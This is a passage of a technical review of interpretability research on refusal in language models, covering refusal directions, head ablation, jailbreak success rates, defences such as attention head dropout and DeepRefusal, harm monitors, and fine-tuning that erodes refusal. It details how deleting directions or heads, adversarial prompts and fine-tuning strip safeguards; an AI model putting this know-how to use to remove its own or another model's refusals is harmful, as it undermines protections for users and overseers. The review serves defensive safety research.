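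GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is the clearest exception so far. Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting its main refusal direction turned only 4% of held-out refusals into coherent answers. Deleting a second direction, estimated at the end of the model's reasoning, turned none into coherent answers. Deleting a third, averaged over the reasoning, removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model is distributed, though three failed candidates don't rule out a single direction. The model's refusals were not robust in general. When its reasoning began with a supplied argument that the request was harmless, GPT-OSS answered six of ten requests it had previously refused, and five of the same ten in a repeat.

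The effect of deleting a direction also depends on how much of the model the edit covers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson's one-layer edit lowered the refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%. A small 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment edited the whole of the same model and left almost no refusals. The refusals that remained after the one-layer edit may therefore come from layers it did not reach, rather than from a second channel. In OLMo-3, a narrower intervention on the refusal direction raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model switched from answering to refusing on 33 and from refusing to answering on 17, while intervening on random directions changed none.

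The replication also tested whether the layer with the strongest refusal signal was essential. The intervention deleted a separate direction at each layer. When it spared the strongest layer, the model complied with 98% of harmful requests, compared with 97% when it spared none. The replication's author concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. But the experiment shows only that the intervention doesn't need that layer, because the deletion in later layers could still remove whatever refusal signal the spared layer wrote. Testing whether refusal can survive without a layer would require blocking that layer alone and checking whether the model still refuses.

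### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions can control refusal in the same model. These directions form a cone, which consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are base directions at right angles to one another. With two base directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane and contains every direction between them. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone had little effect on refusal, though this happened more slowly in larger Qwen models.

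Directions at right angles can still affect each other. If v is at right angles to r, deleting v leaves r · x unchanged at that point in the model. Later layers then compute their outputs from the altered stream, and may write less along r as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that deleting the usual refusal direction weakened another direction at right angles to it in later layers, and vice versa.

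They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if deleting either one leaves the stream's cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer tested. They found several refusal directions that came close to passing. Deleting any of them increased harmful compliance more than deleting a random direction, although the effect shrank with each additional direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting one, and with four or more the effect exceeded that of deleting the usual direction. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but acknowledge that optimising all the directions for the same target answers may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

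### When several directions are several safeguards

Two directions can be independent in this sense without either being a backup for the other. Suppose each head in the toy model writes 1 unit, four of them along direction A and the other four along direction B. The effect of deleting A depends on how later layers use the two signals.

| The model refuses if | Both intact | A deleted |
|---|---|---|
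| A + B is above 4.5 | 8: refuses | 4: complies |
| A and B are both above 3.5 | 4 and 4: refuses | 0 and 4: complies |
| A or B is above 3.5 | 4 and 4: refuses | 0 and 4: refuses |
| A or B is above 3.5, but B's heads write only if they detect A | 4 and 4: refuses | 0 and 0: complies |

A and B would pass the independence test in the first three rows, since deleting A leaves B at 4. They are separate safeguards only in the third row. In the second row, having two directions is a weakness because losing either one stops refusal.

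Wollschläger and colleagues' results look more like the first two rows. Deleting one direction often made the model comply, which wouldn't happen if the remaining directions could sustain refusal without it. Deleting several together had a larger effect. This fits the first row, where the contributions add up, but it would also happen if different requests depended on different directions.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) provides similar evidence from individual features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can separate out and adjust. Removing any one refusal feature could end refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring one feature to its earlier level brought back refusal for only 27 of 182 altered prompts that the model had stopped refusing. Several features therefore seem to be needed together, so additional features aren't necessarily backups.

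Different directions can also share a common component. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as human. Many pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed most in the style of refusal they produced. Some led to remarks about the model not being human, others to terse expressions of confusion or warnings about illegality.

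Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At the main strength tested in Gemma-2-9B, the 11 directions produced refusal rates of 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones, which left little room for differences. Deleting the directions was more informative. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after the deletion.

| Model | Directions for single kinds of refusal | Direction from a mixture of all 11 |
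|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

A direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal worked better than the direction for any single kind. This suggests that averaging isolates a component they share, since it should work poorly if they had nothing in common. Joad and colleagues also split the models' activity into features and found a small core common to many kinds of refusal, as well as more specialised features associated with style and topic. The low figures for single directions are puzzling because the paper also reports that deleting the direction for general safety refusals sharply reduced such refusals on some test sets. In the table's data, deleting it flipped only 1.8% to 14.1% of them. Different test prompts may explain this.

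Work on steering vectors also suggests that one dimension dominates. Developers add these vectors to a model's activations to change traits such as power-seeking, but doing so can also weaken refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing a single refusal component from the vectors was enough to protect safety in most settings, and that removing more brought no meaningful benefit.

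*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) describes refusal as redundant for a different reason. Two methods for choosing neurons agreed on only 3–6% of the neurons that either one chose, yet the researchers could install refusal using either set in all four models they tested. This shows that refusal can be switched on in more than one way. But both sets could act through the same channel, like two groups of heads in the toy model that write along one direction. The finding doesn't show that existing refusals would survive if someone blocked that channel.

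### Refusal in a model without attention heads

Falcon-Mamba-7B has a residual stream but no attention heads. It is a state-space model, which carries information between tokens by updating an internal state instead of attending to earlier positions.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba too. Removing it raised harmful compliance from 10.5% to 41.5%. They then tested whether this direction matched the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. The two models use different coordinates, so the researchers aligned them with a rotation, which can turn a space but not stretch or reshape it. Removing the direction carried over from Llama raised Falcon-Mamba's compliance to 44.0%, while compliance was 9.0% after removing a random direction carried over the same way.

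A single refusal direction therefore doesn't depend on attention heads, and may have more to do with how models learn to refuse than with how they move information between tokens. But removing the direction still left more than half of Falcon-Mamba's responses safe, and adding one direction did not fully defend the model against prompts that asked it to play a persona. The result was also less clear in RWKV-6, another model without attention, where removing the direction raised compliance from 3.0% to 54.7% but removing a random direction raised it to 32.3%.

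### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multiple languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that recognising harm and refusing use separate directions. The harm signal appears while the model reads the request, and the refusal signal appears just after. Some adversarial prompts suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16.

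Deleting the refusal direction can also leave moral judgement largely intact. In OLMo-3, accuracy on 48 questions about right and wrong was 75% before the deletion and 79% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, which is within the range for deleting random directions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 75% to 60.4%, well outside that range, so moral judgement and refusal are less separate in that model.

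*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* shows which heads keep responding when an adversarial prompt succeeds. From about 10,000 attempts, the researchers kept 176 pairs of prompts for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B in which the model refused the plain request but answered the adversarial version. They scored how much each head contributed to the refusal signal and compared the scores within each pair.

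| Heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Little change under adversarial prompts | 80 | 43 |
| Weaker under adversarial prompts | 21 | 20 |
| Stronger under adversarial prompts | 17 | 19 |

The weakened heads were mostly in early layers, and the strengthened ones mostly in middle layers. The researchers call the strengthened heads "Safety-Aligned Heads" and treat them as an important source of the surviving harm signal. But the two groups responded similarly to the words of the original request and differed in their response to the adversarial text around it, so the strengthened heads may partly detect the wording of the attack rather than the harm. The heads that changed little are better evidence that the model still recognises harm. In the later layers examined, removing the strengthened heads lowered activity by only 14% in Llama-3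 and 18% in Llama-2, so other components must also carry the signal.

### Monitoring the surviving signal

A monitor could read the harm signal directly and block a request even if the model is about to answer it. The same researchers built a detector that combines the activity of many components and needs no extra training. They scored it with macro-F1, which penalises both missed harmful inputs and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On ten benchmarks, its average score with Llama-3-8B was 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. With Qwen-7B, the detector averaged 0.860 and the model's refusals 0.506. Scores were lower for some models and benchmarks. The average with Llama-2-7B was 0.752, and the score with Gemma-27B on one set of toxic conversations was only 0.437.

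A monitor is especially prone to false alarms if it responds to the style of adversarial prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector for Falcon-Mamba at first flagged 78% of harmless requests wrapped in adversarial text. After they added such examples to its training data, it flagged none. It also flagged all 100 harmful prompts that they had optimised to evade their defence, although the same kind of attack weakened a detector in a transformer.

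A monitor could provide the arrangement in the third row of the toy model, where either signal can stop a harmful answer, but only if whatever blocks refusal leaves the monitor's signal intact. The detector in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* uses scores derived from the refusal direction, and the study tested it against adversarial prompts but not against deletion of that direction. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it suits a company that runs its own model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

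## Attention head dropout: training refusal to depend on more heads

A developer can also try to build redundancy into the model itself, where it would remain after someone downloads the weights. Huang and colleagues, who had found that removing 20 to 50 heads could stop refusals, retrained the same four models to make refusal depend on more heads. Their method, attention head dropout, switches off a random half of the heads while the model is trained to refuse. It appears to be the most direct attempt so far to make refusal redundant across heads.

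### How random loss should spread refusal

The training data had two parts. The first was 256 harmful requests, each paired with the model's own response, and the second was ordinary instructions, also paired with the model's own responses. Huang and colleagues minimised

0.2 × loss on harmful requests (half the heads off) + 0.8 × loss on ordinary requests (all heads on)

where the loss is high if the model finds the paired response improbable. On harmful requests, a virtual coin toss decided whether each head in each layer stayed on. The method doubled the output of the heads that stayed on, so the average strength of the signal did not change. The heavily weighted second term kept the model's ordinary answers close to what they had been. After training, all heads work normally.

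The toy model shows why this should spread refusal. In the concentrated version, one head supplies 6 of the 8 units, and the threshold for refusal is 4.5. When dropout removes the large head, the others supply at most 4 units even after doubling, so the model complies. This happens half the time, and each failure adds to the loss. With eight equal heads, the model refuses if at least three stay on, which happens 86% of the time. More generally, if head i normally writes cᵢ units, dropout at this rate gives the total a variance of

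c₁² + c₂² + … + c₈²

For a fixed total, this is smallest when all heads contribute equally. It is 8 for the equal heads and about 36.6 for the concentrated version, so training favours more even contributions.

Training could also reduce the loss without spreading refusal over independent heads. Refusal could move into the MLP layers, since dropout is applied only to heads. The heads could also share the work but all write along the same refusal direction, so deleting that direction would still remove all their contributions to refusal at once. Because training drops heads only on harmful requests, the model might also learn to refuse any request when its internal activity looks damaged, and nothing in training would discourage this shortcut.

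### Results on four models

Huang and colleagues repeated their ablation experiment on the retrained models, computing a new refusal direction and head ranking for each. Harmful compliance rose much more slowly as they removed the top-ranked heads. They conclude that disabling any small set of heads no longer undermines safety, but they tested only the sets that their ranking selected. The same slower rise would appear if retraining had made the ranking less accurate, or if the models had learned to refuse whenever heads are removed. To rule out the second explanation, they would have to check whether the models still answer harmless requests with heads removed.

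They also tested the models with four kinds of adversarial prompt. Two versions of AutoDAN evolve fluent prompts by trial and selection, SI-GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, and the adaptive method uses a random search guided by the model's output probabilities. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
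|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

Training with attention head dropout hardly changed the models' ordinary abilities. Across seven benchmarks and four models, the largest fall was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on a test of science questions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusal rates stayed within about 2.5 points of the original models' rates. Llama-2 already refused 79% of these requests, so it had little room to get worse.

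The rates after training are low, but the test used only 50 harmful requests and one automated judge. With 50 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The rates before training also depend heavily on the set-up. Huang and colleagues report that AutoDAN succeeded on all requests with the original Llama-3-8B, while Coalson and Hong measured 0% on the same model with a different implementation and judge. The fall in the table is therefore weak evidence of how this defence compares with others.

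### What the experiment leaves out

The most important omission is a control group of models trained on the same 256 requests without dropout. Huang and colleagues compare their models only with the originals, so the improvement could come from the extra refusal training. They mention in a footnote that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can cause overfitting and noticeably worse performance on ordinary tasks, but they give no safety results for those rates.

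Other studies show that extra refusal training alone can have a large effect. Coalson and Hong tested models trained to recover from the beginning of a harmful answer, without dropout or any other internal disturbance. Averaged over six kinds of adversarial prompt, harmful compliance fell from 14.2% to 2.2% in Llama-2-7B and from 10.9% to 2.2% in Llama-3-8B. Unlike Huang and colleagues' models, these models also became much more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Dropout may therefore have helped, but the published results can't show how much.

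Huang and colleagues also report no attack designed against their defence. They ran existing attack software and don't say whether they optimised the prompts afresh for each retrained model. An obvious further test would be to delete the retrained models' refusal direction, which they computed but used only to rank heads. They report no fine-tuning test either, so it is unknown how well the defence would survive further training. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

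### Training while the refusal direction is suppressed

Two related defences include the control that attention head dropout lacks. They suppress the refusal direction during training, rather than switching off heads, so the model has to find another way to refuse.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) showed why this might help against adversarial prompts. Four kinds of attack all moved the model's activity away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the signal along that direction to its usual level, the attacks largely stopped working. Their method, ReFAT, therefore simulates an attack by deleting the direction on some of the harmful training requests. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, ReFAT re-estimates it every four training steps.

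*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant called DeepRefusal. The paper shares a corresponding author with Huang and colleagues' work, so the two defences are not fully independent. DeepRefusal finds one direction before training and keeps it fixed. At the recommended setting, it selects each layer with a probability of one half, then suppresses the direction at each token in that layer with the same probability, so it affects about a quarter of all positions. It also trains the model to return to refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

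The table compares harmful compliance in the original models, in models trained on the same data without suppression, and in models trained with it.

| Study, model and attack | Original | Same data, no suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama-3-8B, optimised suffix | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| ReFAT, Llama-3-8B, prompts rewritten by another model | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
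| ReFAT, Mistral-7B, human-written prompts | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B, optimised suffix | 24.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B, request hidden in code | 87.1% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-2-7B, request hidden in code | 49.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

In Llama-3-8B, the training data alone gave little protection against some attacks and made one more successful, so suppression accounts for most of the gain. In the Mistral and Llama-2 rows, the data alone produced most of the gain. Readers who see only a before-and-after comparison could therefore credit a defence with nearly all of an improvement that ordinary refusal training would have produced.

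Both defences still fail against some attacks. Yu and colleagues found that optimised prompts could still succeed by pushing the model into another language or slang, probably because they had estimated the refusal direction from standard English requests. Mistral-7B trained with DeepRefusal still complied with 73.5% of requests hidden in code.

### Retests by other groups

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. Xie and colleagues tried a version of their own method that recomputes the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Llama-3-8B trained with that version complied with 75.8% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was deleted, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT.

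In the most careful retest, *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) used a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. They removed refusal directions one after another and counted how many it took before refusal of harmful requests fell clearly below 30%. The original model needed four, and a version trained on the same kind of data without suppression needed five. Their adaptation of ReFAT needed nine after one pass over the data and 12 after three. By this measure, ReFAT made refusal harder to remove, but the ReFAT models also refused 21% to 24% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the original.

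DeepRefusal held up better against adversarial prompts than against direct edits. In Coalson and Hong's retest on Llama-3-8B, its average compliance over six kinds of prompt was 1.8%. Deleting a refusal direction raised compliance to 16.0% or 37.5%, depending on how they estimated the direction, whereas Xie and colleagues had reported 0.2%. The retest also found more refusals of harmless requests. With DeepRefusal, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Gemma-2-2B answered fell from 98% to 34%.

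### Whether more redundancy means more safety

Xie and colleagues' experiment with different amounts of suppression suggests that a model can become more resistant to adversarial prompts without gaining a backup. All versions of Llama-3-8B in this table had the same training data.

| Probability of suppression | Complies: optimised suffix | Complies: request hidden in code | Complies: refusal direction deleted | Refuses harmless requests |
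|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At a dropout probability of 0.3, the model almost never complied with requests hidden in code, but deleting one direction still broke most of its refusals. Training may have strengthened the signal along that direction, so that the code prompts could no longer weaken it enough to prevent refusal. Refusal survived the deletion only at a probability of 0.5.

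Latent adversarial training also protects better against adversarial prompts than against deletion of a refusal direction. This method disturbs the model's internal activity in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse anyway. In Coalson and Hong's tests, a Llama-3-8B trained this way complied with 2.0% of adversarial prompts on average, but with 51.5% of harmful requests after a refusal direction was deleted. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that the training had concentrated Llama-2-7B's representation of refusal instead of spreading it. The model became more resistant to attacks using refusal directions from other models, but more vulnerable to attacks using its own.

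Spreading refusal over many components doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial prompts either. Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma-2-9B, two of which had refusal spread fairly evenly over the tested components. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, one of these two complied with 44.2% and the other with 3.4%. The third version, in which refusal was spread unevenly, fell between them at 38.6%.

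The best evidence that redundancy itself helps comes from Coalson and Hong's own defence. In each round of training, they find a direction that refusal currently depends on, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones deleted. For comparison, they trained a version with only the newest direction deleted in each round, so the model could still rely on the earlier ones.

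Deleting all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the fully trained model's harmful compliance from 0% to 1%, and the comparison model's to 97%. In Gemma-2-2B, the full method cut compliance under adversarial prompts to about a fifth of the comparison model's rate. The two versions differed only in whether training blocked the earlier directions, so this is better evidence than a comparison with an untrained model. One gap is that the two results come from different models.

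The trained models used several signals for refusal. Adding any one of three directions to harmless requests made Llama-3-8B refuse more than 90% of them. Different attacks weakened different directions, and no attack suppressed all of the first five. The other five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful requests, so not all ten work as safeguards.

The redundancy also has limits. When the researchers searched again for a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B after training, they found one whose deletion raised compliance to 17%. When they supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the model continued it in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Across five models and six kinds of adversarial prompt, compliance averaged 1.6% with head dropout and 2.1% with latent adversarial training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Head dropout had a clearer advantage in helpfulness, with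 models answering 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

### Redundancy that a different search removes

Merchan and colleagues tested another way of spreading refusal, with a less encouraging result. They penalised differences between a model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests, while keeping its next-token predictions close to the original's. This should leave no single direction that separates the two kinds of request well. The best version seemed to succeed, because they had to remove 11 directions to bring refusal below their threshold, compared with four for the original model. It also refused only 3.6% of harmless prompts.

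That search had skipped the last fifth of the layers, as is common. When Merchan and colleagues included them, removing three directions was enough to bring the trained model below the threshold, while the original never clearly fell below it in 20 removals. Two of the three directions came from the newly included layers, so training had apparently moved much of the refusal signal there. The original model's result is odd, since a wider search should not make a model harder to break, but the search picks one direction at a time, so having more options can lead to a worse sequence of removals. In a Qwen model, the method gave no benefit even with the narrower search. Each result comes from a single trained model.

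The same problem could affect attention head dropout. Huang and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect before and after training. If training moved refusal into MLP layers, or into heads that act through later components, removing the top-ranked heads would do less damage even if refusal still depended on as few components.

The wording of the training responses may also limit how far refusal spreads. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that, in a small OLMo-2 model, training on refusals with more varied openings made refusal harder to remove by deleting a direction. Attention head dropout trains each model on its own responses, and chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so the data may concentrate refusal in a narrow signal even as dropout spreads it over more heads.

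In the extreme case, a model may learn little more than one sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an adversarially trained Qwen2.5-14B that gave the same reply in 99.66% of 100,000 samples. The share of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that it answered fell from 84% to 50%. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish such a model from one that has become more likely to refuse in general. The paper therefore measures how training changes the probability of many different refusals, including ones the model would not write itself. If the model has learned one stock reply, that reply becomes more likely and the others less likely. Huang and colleagues did not measure how varied their models' refusals were, but the models kept answering harmless requests about as often as before, which makes a collapse into one reply less likely.

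## What fine-tuning and tampering do to redundant safety mechanisms

Redundancy is a good defence against local failures, such as the removal of a head, but fine-tuning changes all the heads together. In the toy model, eight heads supply one unit each, and refusal needs more than 4.5 units. The model can lose any three heads and still refuse, because the remaining five supply 5 units. Fine-tuning that halves the output of all eight leaves only 4 units, so the model no longer refuses.

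Adding more heads without raising their total output would not protect refusals against fine-tuning. Suppose 80 heads write 0.1 units each, so that the total is again 8. Someone removing heads would have to find 35 of them instead of four, but weakening every head by 44% would stop refusals in both versions. Fine-tuning doesn't have to find the heads, because the gradient gives a direction of change for every weight at once. Increasing the margin would help more than adding heads. If the heads wrote 16 units in total, fine-tuning would have to weaken them by 72%.

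Even this picture may be too favourable, because fine-tuning can also leave the refusal signal alone and change what later layers do with it.

### Freezing the weights that refusal depends on

If refusal depended on a fixed set of weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should protect it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They first identified weights that matter for refusals but little for ordinary answers. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the model's total, raised harmful compliance from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

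They then froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
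| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights during fine-tuning slowed the loss of refusal only in the shortest runs. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model complied with 89% of harmful requests even though two-thirds of its weights, including those most important for refusal, were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

The result is consistent with that explanation, but it could also occur without a new route. Freezing a head's weights does not freeze its output, which also depends on the output of earlier layers. In the toy model, fine-tuning could leave all eight heads unchanged but alter an earlier layer so that they no longer receive information about harm, or it could raise the threshold to 8.5. The researchers also didn't compare this with freezing the same share of randomly chosen weights, so the slower loss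 with ten examples might come from training fewer weights.

In the same study, Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. Information about harm is therefore highly redundant in this model, yet fine-tuning on a few dozen harmless examples was enough to stop most refusals. For the same loss of general accuracy, removing the heads with the best classifiers also weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did. Many heads evidently carry the information but aren't needed to turn it into a refusal.

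### Later layers that override an intact warning

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show how a model can keep its information about harm and still lose its refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat in two ways, once on openly harmful examples and once on examples that gave the model a new identity. Both raised its average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, so the two models looked equally damaged when judged by their outputs.

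The fine-tuned models differed internally. The researchers built a harm detector for each layer of the original model and applied these detectors to the fine-tuned versions. In the original, the detectors worked well from about layer 14 of 32 onwards. They worked almost as well after the identity training. After training on openly harmful examples, they still worked in the middle layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19.

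Leong and colleagues conclude that the openly harmful examples disrupted the transmission of the harm signal in the upper layers. But they fitted the detectors to the original model, so the signal could instead have moved to a direction those detectors don't measure. The identity-training result doesn't have this problem, because the detectors kept working and so must still have been picking up something.

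They then measured which layers changed the first word of the answer. In both models, the last MLP layer made the largest direct contribution, raising the scores of words that typically open a compliant answer. Attention in the upper layers had the same effect. Training on the openly harmful examples also lowered the scores of words such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 for the identity training.

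Fine-tuning damaged more than the first word of the response. When the researchers supplied the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the fine-tuned models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without those tokens. A safety system prompt improved this only slightly.

The identity training is the more instructive case for redundancy. Adding more harm-detecting heads in the early and middle layers would not have helped, because harm detection there still worked. The failure came in later layers, where fewer components determine how the answer begins, and training had shifted all of them towards compliance.

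Detectors in layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after both kinds of fine-tuning, so a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could keep monitoring those layers.

### Backup heads that learn the same mistake

Researchers can watch redundant heads during fine-tuning in GPT-2 Small's name circuit, which has documented backups. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained the model on 6,360 sentences like the one about Mary and John, in both correct and corrupted versions. They call training on the corrupted versions "toxic", but those sentences contain wrong names, not harmful content.

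Training on correct sentences strengthened the existing circuit. The logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes over the data and to 26.8 after 100. At least one backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution grew from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative heads, which lower the right name's score, also grew stronger.

One corrupted dataset ended each sentence with a name that had not appeared earlier in it. After three passes, "Mary" still had the highest score in one example, but its lead over "Elizabeth" was only 0.3. The name movers could no longer copy the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from "John" but now steered them away from both names. They found the same kind of corruption in the backup heads and the negative heads.

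The circuit has three name movers and eight backups, but all 11 heads rely on the same four S-inhibition heads to direct their attention. When fine-tuning corrupted those four heads, it misdirected the backups along with the name movers they normally replace.

Another dataset ended each sentence with the repeated name, as in "John gave the drink to John". After five passes, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted "John", and the negative heads suppressed "John" instead of "Mary".

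Backups can compensate for an ablated head because the ablation leaves them intact, but fine-tuning can change the backups too. If the training data rewards "John", any head that restores the score of "Mary" increases the loss, and the next update weakens or redirects it. By the same reasoning, if a backup restores refusals during harmful fine-tuning, the next updates will weaken or redirect that backup.

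Despite this, backups may still be useful, since weakening them could take extra training steps, though Chhabra and colleagues did not measure that. They tracked self-repair for one name mover while training on correct sentences, and found that it grew steadily until an abrupt shift. But they measured self-repair in units of logit difference, which itself grew more than sevenfold over the longest run, so the model may not have restored a larger share of what it lost.

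When they retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the original circuit came back stronger than before. Dhoka and colleagues similarly restored refusals in pruned chat models with a small amount of data. Quick recovery helps developers repair a model, but it may also mean that unwanted behaviour is just as easy to recover after safety training.

A direct test for refusal would take two versions of a chat model that differ mainly in how many heads support refusal, fine-tune both on the same data, and compare how quickly they start to comply with requests they previously refused. Models trained with and without attention head dropout would suit this test, but Huang and colleagues did not report running it.

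### Refusal loss from training on mathematics

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusal, even when the data has nothing to do with safety. *When Thinking Backfires* measured this in eight open models trained on mathematics. After training on GSM8K problems with worked solutions, the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points in Mixtral-8x7B and almost not at all in four of the other models. Training on plain arithmetic without worked solutions raised the average by only about 1 point.

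The researchers also built a dataset of similar text that only required the model to copy information. Training on it did not change the rate of harmful answers, so the cause seems to be the reasoning in mathematics problems rather than their wording.

The style of reasoning strongly affected the rate of harmful answers. The researchers edited one set of solutions to include shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and removed shortcuts from another set. The rate rose by an average of 15 points with the shortcuts and 2 points without them. Mixtral's rate rose by 29 points even without them, so shortcuts can't fully explain its increase.

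The evidence suggests that the damage lies outside the heads that support refusal. The study identified these heads in Qwen3-4B before training the model on mathematics. After the training, they still shifted their attention towards the empty reasoning space in the same way, but refusals and compliant answers had become harder to tell apart in the model's internal activity. At least part of the heads' behaviour therefore survived without preserving refusal, though they might have been writing something different, since attention shows only where a head reads.

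The study's evidence about training itself comes from MLP neurons that were especially active when the model refused. Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful answers by 13.3 points on average, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered them by 2.2 points. Accuracy in mathematics also fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for the random neurons. The neurons that refusal depends on seem to help with mathematics too, so training for mathematics is likely to change them.

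To quantify this conflict, the researchers combined two changes in the neurons' activity:

conflict = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

where a is the average drop in activity on harmful requests and b is the average rise on mathematics problems. The score is high only if both are large. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.4, it is 0.4, but if b is only 0.05, it falls to about 0.09. Across eight checkpoints from one training run, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers in Qwen3-4B. The average over four models was 0.65, and in Phi-3.5-Mini it was only 0.30. Two quantities that both drift in one direction during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, so this is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the experiment that switched the neurons off.

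This kind of sharing limits the protection that redundancy provides. If all eight heads in the toy model also helped with mathematics, training on mathematics would alter all eight. Redundant components protect a behaviour against a change only if some of them are not involved in whatever is changing.

### Training a model to resist tampering

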